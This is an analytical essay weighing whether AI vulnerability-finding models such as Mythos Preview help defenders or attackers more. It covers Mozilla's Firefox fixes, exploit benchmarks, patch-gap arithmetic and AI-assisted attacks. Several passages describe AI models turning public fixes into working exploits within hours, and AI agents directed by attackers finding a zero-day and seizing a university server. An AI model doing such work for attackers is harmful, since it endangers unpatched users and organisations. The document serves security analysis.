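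Mozilla has some protection against this problem because it decides what goes into Firefox. In May its engineers planned to have models check each change as it entered the code, as well as search existing files. Such checks could catch many new bugs before they reached users. But Holley thinks defenders also need the code to stay understandable, which these checks would not ensure. The footnote is better read as a condition on his argument than as a refutation of it. Mozilla can try to meet that condition, but a company that ships AI-written code nobody has read has given up on meeting it.

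### From finding bugs to winning

Even if Mozilla could find every bug, it would still have to fix them and get the fixes to users in order to win. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which uses Mozilla's public data, argues that when bugs become cheap to find, the shortage shifts to people who can review and release fixes. In the post, Holley says little about this beyond advising other teams to drop everything else and get to work.

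Defenders have one large advantage at this stage, because a fix removes a bug for good, whereas an attacker who finds a bug can use it only until someone else finds and fixes it. Schneier made this point in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (14 May 2026) about the 271 Firefox bugs, which "will never again be available to attackers". Defenders don't need to know whether an attacker had already found them.

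Access to source code gives defenders only a limited advantage. A company that keeps its code private can let a model read it while attackers have only the compiled program, but Schneier expects models to get good at finding bugs in compiled programs too. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can search it. Mozilla's advantages over outsiders in April were its bug records, its test machines, engineers who knew the code, and early access to a restricted model, which was always likely to be the shortest-lived of the four.

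Schneier endorsed Mozilla's conclusion on 29 April, quoting Holley's claim about winning decisively and writing, "They're right." He added that this assumed defenders "can patch, and push those patches out to users quickly". His reasoning applies to any model that is good at finding bugs, so he could agree with Mozilla even though he thought Anthropic had exaggerated what was special about Mythos.

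The day before, he and Barath Raghavan had posted a more guarded version, *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026). They expected AI to favour defence over offence "eventually, probably". They were most confident about systems where bugs are easy to confirm and patch, including web browsers. They were much less hopeful about cars, fridges, electrical transformers and old banking systems, many of which nobody can update quickly. They recommended restrictive firewalls for these and expected perhaps a few years of constant hacks.

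Firefox is close to the best case for Holley's argument. It normally updates itself, and Mozilla has sped up its releases since September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). Even for Firefox, Schneier's condition does not fully hold. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes attacks built from Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users. Holley's conclusion about "defenders" also covers many organisations that are much worse placed than Mozilla, and he offers little evidence about them.

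### Designing bugs out

Mozilla can also redesign Firefox so that a whole class of bugs stops being useful to attackers. Its engineers saw this approach working when they read the logs of their AI searches, and they found that "even more rewarding" than fixing more bugs.

The case involves JavaScript, the language used for scripts on web pages and for parts of Firefox's privileged parent process. JavaScript objects inherit default behaviour from shared objects called prototypes. An attacker who alters a prototype in the parent process can change how unrelated code behaves there, a technique known as prototype pollution. *But You Told Me You Were Safe* (Lotfi, 2022) describes how a contestant at the Pwn2Own hacking competition used it to escape Firefox's sandbox in 2022.

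Mozilla fixed that bug, but it had received several clever reports of this kind and didn't want to keep fixing them one at a time. It decided to freeze the prototypes so that nothing could alter them. The work apparently began with a 2022 Mozilla task, *Try to automatically seal Object/Array/Function constructors/prototypes*, in which an engineer contrasts the earlier "spot fix" with this "structural fix". But some existing code relied on altering built-in functions, and one version of the change broke Mozilla's automated tests. The engineers withdrew that version and froze the prototypes in a smaller part of the browser first.

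Four years later, AI models searching for sandbox escapes tried many times to use prototype pollution, and the frozen prototypes stopped them without anyone having to find the individual bugs involved. The engineers didn't say how many attempts there were, and the models found other ways out of the sandbox. But the result is good evidence that a design change can protect against an attacker that didn't exist when Mozilla made the change.

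This supports Holley's belief in layered defences, but it also helps critics who think he puts too much faith in finding bugs. One commenter on Schneier's post of 29 April, "somebody", called it "the original sin" to write incorrect software and then try to find all the mistakes. The commenter wanted programmers to design programs to be correct and prove that they are, and cited Turing and Gödel to argue that bug-hunting can't succeed. Turing showed that no single method can answer certain questions about every possible program, but that doesn't prevent people from finding all the bugs in a particular one. The commenter is more convincing on the practical point that people have found more bugs every time they have looked harder.

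Cable makes a more moderate version of the case. He argues that programmers have known for decades how to prevent many of the bugs that models now find, so software makers should remove whole classes of them. He cites estimates that memory-safe languages such as Rust could prevent about 60 to 70% of vulnerabilities in products written in unsafe languages. On Android, memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of reported serious vulnerabilities in 2019 to 35% in 2022, while Google wrote more of its new code in safer languages and left much of the old code alone. Google warned that this correlation doesn't prove the safer languages caused the drop. Cable's best argument is that a safer language's guarantees still hold even when stronger models can find more bugs in C++ code.

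Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure and tested Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories, reached a similar view. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that patching faster will not be enough. It recommends designs in which a flaw in one part of a program gives an attacker no access to the rest, and defences that stop an attack from reaching the flaw. Cloudflare sells such defences, and Cable's company sells tools for preventing bugs in new code, so both have a commercial interest in this conclusion.

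Holley had partly answered this objection in his post, noting that a full rewrite would be costly and that Rust prevents only certain classes of bug, though very common ones. Finding the bugs in the existing code also protects users sooner than a rewrite would. The objection is stronger against his conclusion than against Mozilla's work. If developers keep writing the same kinds of bug, defenders have to keep finding nearly all of them, every month, before a patient attacker finds two that can be combined in an attack.

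AI may also make redesign easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published two months before Mozilla's announcement, said it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI, but noted a suggestion that models could rewrite large codebases to make them more secure. If they can do that reliably for a browser, Mozilla will be able to rewrite its old C++ without putting off other work.

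## The case that the result was oversold

Holley's argument depends on Mythos Preview having made the difference at Mozilla. Davi Ottenheimer, who runs the security consultancy flyingpenguin, says nobody has shown that it did. He criticized Anthropic in *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, which he posted on the flyingpenguin blog on 13 April, eight days before Mozilla's announcement. In May the technology news site The Register asked him about Mozilla's longer post, and he expanded his answer into a second flyingpenguin essay, *Could Mozilla Security Hot Air Fill Mythos Sails?*. Both essays are scathing, but he accepts that Mozilla fixed real bugs, and he told one reader that he had never denied that Mythos was an improvement. He objects that Anthropic and Mozilla claimed far more than they gave outsiders the means to check.

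### The Firefox 147 exploit test

Before Mozilla's 271, the best-known number about Mythos and Firefox was 181, the number of times the model wrote a working exploit in Anthropic's test on Firefox 147. Ottenheimer read the system card's description of that test and thought it undermined the result.

The test started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. The model got five tries at each of 50 crash categories, for 250 runs, and could look through all the crashes and choose which to develop. Anthropic used only Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox, inside test software that imitated the process in which Firefox displays a page. Anthropic gave a score of 1 for full success, which meant reading a secret and copying it to another directory, something a script on a web page cannot do. Partial control (a crash the model could steer) scored 0.5, and anything less scored 0.

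Mythos fully succeeded in 181 runs, or 72.4% of them. When Anthropic repeated the test without the crashes from the two bugs Mythos had used almost every time, the full success rate fell to 4.4%. *Firefox 147*, a web page that summarises the test, lists scores for all three models Anthropic tried, including Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Claude model.

| | Full success, all crashes | Full or partial, all crashes | Full success, two bugs removed | Full or partial, two bugs removed |
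|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 0.8% | 12.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | about 0% | 7.6% |
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 85.2% |

Ottenheimer concluded that two lucky bugs had produced the headline figure, and that without them Mythos was indistinguishable from Sonnet 4.6 "within any reasonable confidence interval". He is right about the two bugs but wrong that the models are indistinguishable without them. If Anthropic again ran each model 250 times, which is consistent with the percentages, Mythos had 11 full successes and Sonnet had two. If the models were equally good, a gap that wide would appear by chance only about 2% of the time, though this estimate is rough because all the runs drew on the same crashes. The difference is much clearer when partial successes are included. Mythos got at least partial control in about 213 runs, and Sonnet in about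 30.

Mythos was free to pick its target, so the 72.4% figure measures how often it succeeded when two of the available bugs were easy to exploit, and the 4.4% figure measures how it did with harder bugs. Neither is the share of bugs that it can exploit. The system card also counts distinct bugs, and Mythos exploited four while Opus 4.6 exploited one. Four bugs sounds much less alarming than 181 exploits. But the other two models had the same two easy bugs available, and Opus succeeded fully in only two of 250 runs, while Sonnet almost never did.

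Ottenheimer had an answer to this. Mythos had not found the bugs, because Anthropic supplied them. Nor had it shown better judgement in choosing among them, he argued, because Sonnet picked out the same two. That left only the work of turning a chosen bug into an exploit, which he called "mechanical follow-through" and said competitive hacking teams had had software to help with for a decade. (He presents Sonnet's good judgement as something Anthropic admitted. The system card offers it as a hypothesis, based on reading a few transcripts.)

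"Mechanical" understates the difficulty of turning a known bug into an exploit, which is usually the harder step. Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), posted the same day as Ottenheimer's essay, says that finding a bug to fix is easier for AI than finding and exploiting one, and that this gap was helping defenders. The software libraries Ottenheimer mentions are useful mainly to people who already know how to write exploits. But Carlini and colleagues reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had set Mythos to work overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

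Two benchmarks that came out after Ottenheimer's essay are also evidence against his argument. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. ExploitBench, built by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, scores each bug separately, so two easy bugs can't account for most of the total. It covers 41 old bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos reached the top level, running code of its own choosing, on 21 of them. No other model reached that level on any bug with the standard harness, though one did on two bugs when run with proprietary software. On ExploitGym, which covers 898 bugs in a wider range of programs, Mythos exploited 157 as intended within two hours, and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. Cheng and Lucas work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but ExploitBench's developers verified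 Anthropic's results on their benchmark. Mythos still failed on more than four fifths of the ExploitGym bugs, even with some of the usual defences switched off.

In the Firefox 147 test, Mythos was much better than its predecessors at writing exploits. But Mozilla used it to find bugs, which is a different task, so the test has little bearing on the 271 bugs Mythos found.

Even sceptics confused the two tasks. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), which Schneier wrote with David Lie, mostly calls for better evidence, yet it describes the 181 as "usable attacks" built from vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 had found those vulnerabilities, and none of the attacks had to get past the sandbox. Ottenheimer also complained that a 29-page emergency briefing by the Cloud Security Alliance and others, whose many contributors included Schneier, repeated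 the 181 and the 72% without mentioning the 4.4%.

### What Anthropic left out

Ottenheimer counted seven pages on cybersecurity in the 244-page system card. He looked there for a list of CVEs, a breakdown by severity, a rate of false alarms and a comparison with existing tools such as fuzzers, all of which he would expect from any serious security lab, and found none of them. Anthropic's longer technical post does discuss fuzzers and describes a 16-year-old flaw they had missed in the video software FFmpeg, but one missed bug can't replace a comparison. When a reader apparently pointed to that post, Ottenheimer replied that the gap between the two documents was exactly his complaint.

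Anthropic's claim to have found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities was also an extrapolation. According to Carlini and colleagues, outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand. They agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. This is good evidence that the model rates bugs sensibly, but poor evidence of how often it raises false alarms, which Schneier and Lie thought was the figure that mattered. They noted that similar models that catch nearly every real bug also report convincing flaws in code that had already been fixed.

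This objection is much weaker against Mozilla, whose engineers fixed all 271 bugs and had a test case for nearly all of them. A reader named Miguel Farah, commenting on Schneier's post of 29 April, asked how many raw reports Mozilla had thrown out to arrive at 271. Mozilla's May post doesn't give that number. It would help other teams estimate how much work the method takes, but it doesn't affect whether the 271 bugs were real.

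Ottenheimer's first essay also stressed that no Glasswing partner had confirmed a specific finding. He wrote that six days after the launch, and Mozilla's announcement soon made the point out of date, although Mozilla was not one of the eleven named partners. In flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026), he conceded that a concrete claim was "better than silence" but said this one collapsed because the security notice credited Claude with only three bugs. He had excluded the rollups because none named Anthropic. When a reader posted a Mozilla developer's explanation of the missing credits, Ottenheimer took it as proof of a second misattribution, though Mozilla's announcement had already said that its own team ran the model.

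In the same essay, Ottenheimer also looked at the kinds of bug involved. Of 25 CVEs credited to Anthropic in the notices for Firefox 148 and 150, he counted 23 in memory-safety code, in parts of the browser that fuzzers had tested for a decade. None was a sandbox escape. He inferred that Claude was a productive extra tool for finding familiar bugs and had shown no sign of finding bugs that existing tools couldn't. But those 25 were the bugs Anthropic had reported from outside Mozilla, so they are the wrong sample for judging what Mythos found at Mozilla. Mozilla's own finds included sandbox escapes, which it calls "notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing", though it did not say how many of the 271 were sandbox escapes.

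Under the first essay, a reader called Chris accused Ottenheimer of cherry-picking. Britain's AI Security Institute had found that Mythos was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Ottenheimer answered that the network had no defenders, and that the Institute itself could not say whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. That is a fair reading of the Institute's report, but his essay went further and concluded that Mythos wins where defences are absent and loses where they are present. One of his two main examples was an outside test in which the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. That test used an early version of the model, and Anthropic describes the results as a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Mythos had hijacked ten fully patched open-source programs, though the tests were Anthropic's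 own.

### Whether Mozilla contradicted itself

Ottenheimer's second essay accuses Mozilla of relying on three claims that can't all be true. Its earlier security work was rigorous, 271 bugs survived that work, and Mythos was uniquely necessary to find them. He argues that any two of these rule out the third:

- If the work was rigorous and 271 bugs survived anyway, a concentrated effort with existing tools could have found them, so Mythos was only one option among several.
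- If the work was rigorous and only Mythos could find what was left, there should have been few bugs left to find.
- If the earlier work was inadequate, the 271 make sense, but then Mozilla has relabelled years of underinvestment as a new capability.

A team can work rigorously and still miss bugs that its tools and people can't find, so the argument is mistaken in equating rigour with finding nearly everything. If 271 bugs survived years of careful fuzzing, that is some reason to think more fuzzing would not have found them.

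Only experts could find the bugs that fuzzers missed, and Mozilla had said in April that their work was "bottlenecked on scarce human expertise". Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an expert needs a month to find one such bug and Mozilla has ten experts who do nothing else. They would need more than two years to find 271, and developers would be adding new bugs the whole time. On this account, the earlier work was rigorous even though the bugs survived it and a model that reads code like an expert found them quickly.

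Mozilla didn't make the third claim either. It said that an elite human could have found every bug, that Opus 4.6 had found many others, and that any team could start with "a modern model". Ottenheimer could fairly object to the emphasis, because crediting 271 bugs to one named product makes it easy to think the product was essential, and many people did think so.

His charge of underinvestment is partly right too. With much more money, Mozilla might have hired more experts and found some of these bugs years ago. Farah, in his comment on Schneier's blog, took the number as a sign of poor code and shallow review. But nearly every software maker has too few experts, and most have less money than Mozilla to hire them. If a model makes expert-level code reading cheap, the lower price is the new capability, whether or not Mozilla spent too little in the past.

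### The missing comparison

Ottenheimer's better argument, which doesn't depend on any contradiction, is that Mozilla did not separate the models' contribution from its engineers'. Mozilla explained its sudden success in May by saying that the models had become much more capable and that its engineers had become much better at steering them, running many at once and filtering the results. It said that Opus 4.6 had found "an impressive amount" of unknown vulnerabilities in the same harness but gave no total, and then credited 271 bugs to Mythos. Ottenheimer compared this to an athlete who credits a soft drink for a fast mile without publishing a time from before the drink.

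He wanted Mozilla to run both Mythos and the tools Mozilla already used on the same code, then publish which bugs both found and which only one found. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* reports that he made the same criticism to The Register, and that he had tried two cheaper Claude models himself and matched two of the Mythos finds.

Some of his supporting points are weaker. He quotes Mozilla's statement that AI analysis provides "much more comprehensive coverage" of the sandbox boundary and asks what it is more comprehensive than, but he leaves out the first half of the sentence, which is about fuzzing. Mozilla did not, however, give a measurement to support the comparison. He also argues that if Mozilla can easily swap one model for another, the pipeline must matter more than the model. But an easily replaced part can still determine how well the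 whole system works, and Mozilla said that better models had improved every stage of its pipeline.

Readers of LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, argued over whether Mozilla owed anyone a comparison. On 24 April aphedges (2026), in *another positive from the blog*, recommended Ottenheimer's first essay and said that Anthropic's report made much weaker claims than its marketing did. aphedges also objected to Mozilla's comparison of models, saying that a good experiment would run them on the same code under the same conditions and test the results for statistical significance. Three days later, malmedal (2026) replied that Mozilla's post was clearly not academic research. malmedal said that the people who wrote it were busy improving their software, and that their result was still "a very useful and timely data-point" for anyone evaluating Mythos. malmedal added that anyone who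 wanted a proper paper could write one, using the post as a source.

malmedal is right that a browser maker can report what it fixed without running a trial, and another team needs no control group to conclude that the method is worth trying. But nobody can write the missing paper from the blog post, because the post lacks the necessary data, and in April most outsiders could not run Mythos to collect their own. Statistical significance was also the lesser problem. A gap between 22 bugs and 271 is far too big to be chance. The trouble is that several things changed at once, including the model, the harness, the number of people and the amount of code they searched.

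A fair comparison of Opus 4.6 and Mythos would have been awkward because Mozilla used Opus first. It had been fixing the bugs that Opus found, which left fewer easy ones for Mythos, but it had also been improving the harness, which helped Mythos. To control for both, the engineers would have had to run the two models on the same old version of Firefox, with the same harness and budget, and then sort through many duplicate findings. They were working long days to ship fixes, so it is understandable that they didn't. Publishing the number of bugs that Opus had found would have taken much less effort and answered part of the objection.

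Whether the result was oversold matters to buyers because, by Ottenheimer's figures, Anthropic priced Mythos Preview at five times the rate for Opus 4.6. In June, flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) advised readers to put off any purchase or strategy that depended on the claims about Mythos until 6 July, when Anthropic's promised public report was due.

### Schneier's statement in June

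Schneier had praised Mozilla's result in April, but on 8 June he appeared to change his mind. He complained that the press had repeated Anthropic's claims so uncritically that everyone now believed Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, "Which is just not true." He gave no evidence for this. In the same post he criticised Anthropic for refusing to release details about its Glasswing results, and a reader, Chris Drake, replied that Schneier couldn't yet make that claim without the data.

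This is less of a reversal than it looks, because Schneier on Security had already called the launch "very much a PR play" on 13 April. He accepted that the new models could write exploits without human help and chain several bugs together, but he doubted that finding the bugs required Mythos, because the security company Aisle had reproduced the finds Anthropic showcased with older, cheaper models. He wasn't sure whether the big change had just happened or had happened six months earlier. His essay with Raghavan later that month made a similar allowance. A commenter quotes Schneier on Security as saying that even if last year's models could have found the same bugs, those of five years ago could not. His endorsement of Mozilla's conclusion also did not depend on Mythos being special.

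In mid-April Schneier and Lie called it "unclear how much of an advance" the new models were, but by June Schneier was sure that Mythos was no better at finding bugs. The published tests, though limited, suggest that it was better. Carlini and colleagues ran three models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source programs. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each produced roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two least serious grades, and Mythos produced 595. On CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities, Mythos scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

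Anthropic ran both tests, and many of the milder crashes may have had no security consequences. Ottenheimer also objected that CyberGym gives the model a description of each bug before it starts looking. These are good reasons to doubt the size of the advantage, but they don't support Schneier's claim that there was none.

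## The case that attackers gain first

If Schneier is right that other models find bugs as well as Mythos does, restricting Mythos does little to hold back attackers, who can use those models instead. Doubts about Anthropic's marketing therefore don't reassure the security researchers, corporate security chiefs and government agencies who expect attackers to gain first. Few of them dispute that Mozilla made Firefox safer, but they worry about how much work attackers and defenders each still have to do after finding a bug.

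After finding a bug, a defender has to confirm it, write and review a fix, test that the fix breaks nothing else, release it and wait for users to install it. An attacker can skip all of that. The exploit doesn't have to be reliable, since one that fails on half its targets still works on the other half. Making bugs easier to find shortens the search for both sides, but the defender has more steps left.

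### For now or for good

Anthropic itself has warned of a dangerous transition period. When it launched Project Glasswing, it wrote that abilities like Mythos's would soon spread, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". In its May progress report, it predicted that such models would eventually let developers catch bugs before release. Until then, it said, people would find bugs quickly and patch them slowly, which "presents new risks". Carlini and colleagues also expected defence to dominate in the long run but called the transition "fraught".

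These warnings also advertise the model, but organisations with no stake in selling it have issued similar ones. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), wrote that AI in skilled hands could exploit "technical debt at scale and at pace", as Computer Weekly reported. Technical debt means the problems that build up from shortcuts in old software. Whitehouse expected a "forced correction" and told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates to everything they run.

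More than 60 people contributed to the emergency briefing that Ottenheimer criticised, and over 250 security chiefs reviewed it in a single weekend, according to the SANS Institute (2026), a training organisation that helped publish it. A SecurityWeek article about the briefing called the months of restricted access a "phoney war" that would end once criminal gangs and governments had Mythos too.

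Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, described two possible futures in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In the optimistic one, models are one step past human ability, so there is "a huge but finite pool of flaws" that defenders can find and fix. In the pessimistic one, every new model reveals kinds of flaw nobody had imagined. Stamos said it was hard to predict which to expect. He now works at Corridor, the same security company as Cable, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

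Attackers could gain first in either scenario. In the optimistic one, they gain only until defenders have fixed the existing flaws, which is roughly what Anthropic expects. A permanent advantage would require something like an endless supply of new kinds of flaw or a large amount of software that nobody ever patches. The flaws the models have found so far mostly belong to familiar types, which is evidence against an endless supply of new kinds, but there is already a lot of software that nobody patches.

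### How a fix reaches users

A fix for Firefox goes through several stages before it protects everyone. An engineer first adds it to the source code, which anyone can read. Mozilla then tests it and ships it in a release. Firefox downloads the release in the background but needs a restart to apply it, so someone who leaves the browser open for a week keeps running the old version. Other products, including Thunderbird and the privacy-focused Tor Browser, share Firefox's code. Their developers have to add the fix and make their own releases, which users have to install.

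The patch gap is the time between the first of these stages and the last. It is dangerous because a fix points to the flaw it repairs. In the invented list bug, the fix might be one new line that checks whether an item still exists before Firefox draws it. Mozilla hides the bug report, but a reader can still see that line and guess that the item sometimes didn't exist.

Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so outsiders can't see a fix until the update ships. They can then compare the old program with the new one, which is harder than reading source code.

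Working back from a fix to an exploit used to take scarce specialists days or weeks. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) gives some examples. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant fix. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks. The security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit. Vendors could release fixes monthly and roll them out in stages because most attackers took even longer to produce an exploit.

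Security fixes also give attackers clues about the bugs they remove. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April removed bugs from up-to-date copies of Firefox, but anyone who wanted to attack out-of-date copies could study those changes instead of searching the whole browser.

### Exposure to a slow attacker and a fast one

The numbers in this example are invented. A fix enters the public source code on day 0 and the release ships on day 14. Five per cent of users never update. Each day, a quarter of the other users still on the old version install the new one.

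One attacker needs 30 days to turn the fix into an exploit and another needs one day. A user who hasn't installed the fix is exposed once the attacker has the exploit.

| Day | Users without the fix | Exposed to the 30-day attacker | Exposed to the one-day attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 14 (release) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 15 | 76% | 0% | 76% |
| 17 | 45% | 0% | 45% |
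| 21 | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| 29 | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| 30 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

By the time the slow attacker is ready, almost everyone who will ever update has done so. The fast attacker can attack every user for two weeks before any of them can install the fix. Over the first 60 days, the average user is exposed to the slow attacker for about a day and a half and to the fast one for 19 days.

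If Mozilla shipped the release on day 7 instead, average exposure to the fast attacker would fall from 19 days to between 12 and 13, while exposure to the slow attacker would hardly change. So if attackers have sped up, faster releases matter much more than they used to.

Users of a second product built on the same code would be exposed for much longer. If its developers shipped the fix 30 days after Mozilla did, and its users updated at the same rate as Firefox users, the average user would be exposed to the slow attacker for about 19 days and to the fast one for about 48.

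### How quickly models turn fixes into exploits

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how fast an attacker can work with AI. They gave six Claude models the code changes for 18 security fixes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which shipped in Firefox 148 and 149. The models also received Mozilla's severity ratings and copies of the engine from before and after each fix, but not the hidden bug reports.

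Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 bugs, the first in about 12 minutes. It turned eight into working exploits in roughly 12 hours, and the first exploit took just under an hour. Firefox users would have waited another 18 days for the release that fixed that bug. The median wait for the 18 fixes was 19 days, which the team called fast by industry standards.

Weaker models could do some of this too. With its safeguards switched off, Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, triggered 11 of the bugs and exploited two. Opus 4.5, several versions older, triggered only two.

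The exploits worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, so an attacker targeting Firefox users would still have needed another bug to escape the sandbox. The models also had a hint that real attackers lack before a release ships, when Mozilla hasn't yet announced which changes are security fixes or how severe the bugs are. Attackers have to pick the fixes out from all the ordinary changes, but the attacks on unreleased Firefox fixes that Ament, Edelman and Barry described suggest that this obstacle isn't large.

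Xiao and colleagues then repeated the test on 21 flaws in the kernel, or core, of Windows, without source code. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of them within six hours, for about $2,200. For a further $15,700, or about $2,000 each, it produced eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. No other model produced any. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos triggered 13 of those. The flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the computer, so an attacker would first need another way in.

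By November the price of an exploit had fallen further, though perhaps only because OpenAI had found targets that were cheaper to exploit. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that the company's system reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per exploit.

Xiao and colleagues showed in tests that writing an N-day exploit, formerly the step that most needed an expert, can take hours. They concluded that the "binding constraint" on N-day attacks is now a few thousand dollars and access to a model. That conclusion goes further than their tests, because an attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, and they acknowledge that these steps take time.

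It's harder to say how much faster real attacks have become. The security chiefs' briefing, *The “AI Vulnerability Storm”* (2026), reports that the time to exploit a vulnerability fell from about 2.3 years in 2018 to about nine hours in 2026. A decline is believable, but its size is hard to interpret because a few old bugs that attackers first use years later can raise an average enormously. Mandiant's 2020 study described delays of weeks or months for most of its cases. Mythos also couldn't have caused much of the decline, because the briefing reported it within a week of the model's announcement.

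Verizon's annual study of data breaches has a similar problem with dates. According to Hive Security, the 2026 edition found that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, more than by any other method. Verizon usually covers the year to the previous October, so most of those breaches probably happened before Mythos existed. The figure shows that slow patching was already harmful.

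### Attacks with AI-found flaws

In May, Google described what it believed was the first known attempt by criminals to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI. The flaw let an attacker who already had a valid password bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing servers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says the criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, and that Google "may have prevented" this by finding it first and alerting the vendor.

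Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to exploit it. Its evidence was mostly the style of the exploit script, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. That style is a good sign that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google also noted that the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic, a kind of error that language models are better at spotting than fuzzers are.

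Amazon had much better evidence in a case it made public in November, because the attackers had left their control panel on the internet without a password. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) describes what Amazon reconstructed from the panel. In September an operator, whom Amazon linked to China with moderate confidence, chose the targets and told a group of AI agents to take control of them, leaving the methods to the agents. In about 11 minutes, the agents found a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, software that research teams use to label medical scans, and used it to write files to a university's server. They later took full control of the machine.

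The 11 minutes came after a day of failed attempts to break in, according to *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026). The software was also an easy target because it required no login by default. An AI that can break into such a server isn't necessarily a threat to an up-to-date browser.

The events that followed are a good example of a patch gap. The maintainers put a fix in the public source code on 19 October, but by 21 November, 33 days later, they still had not released a fixed version that users could install. On 25 November, Bailey (2026) reported in *CVE-2026-133968 AI Agent Zero-Day, Drupal, Rackspace* that version 0.8.6 contained the fix and that the US agency CISA had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are exploiting.

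Attackers have also automated the use of N-days, flaws that have already been patched. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a system, reported by Google and Mandiant in November, that exploited such flaws without human input. Google attributed the attack to Russian-speaking hackers and called it the first fully automated AI cyberattack, according to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Google also found that such tools give up stealth for speed, leaving noisy traces that help defenders who are watching.

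These cases show that attackers have begun to do what the warnings predicted, but not how often. Investigators learned about one from a control panel left open by mistake. Careful attackers who use AI leave less evidence, and an exploit written with a model's help may look like any other. Neither the May case nor the MONAI one involved a browser, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used Mythos Preview in an attack.

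### Who can use such models

Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one of the forum members who got into Mythos Preview on its first day worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using details that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. When Bloomberg published its story on 21 April, the day of Mozilla's announcement, the group had been using the model for two weeks and still had access.

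Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the story relied on documents and one person familiar with the matter. Anthropic said only that it was investigating. The episode seems to have done no harm, but it suggests that a well-funded intelligence service could also have gained access, and that its access would be less likely to become public.

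On 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic itself widened access by releasing Fable 5 to the public. Within days, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended access to both, according to The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By October, when its tiered scheme began, Anthropic was again offering a Mythos model.

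Other companies have caught up with Mythos Preview and perhaps passed it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, announced in November, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, according to The Hacker News. Mythos Preview scored about 17%, though the two tests may have used different time limits. OpenAI also restricts its model to selected customers. It credits the model with helping to find the 81 Firefox flaws reported that month, all of high severity.

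Restrictions of this kind don't work on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. No company can see what a criminal asks one of these models or cut off their access. Stamos estimated in April that defenders had "something like six months" before these models caught up at finding bugs. After that, he expected every ransomware gang to be able to find and use bugs cheaply and without leaving traces for the police.

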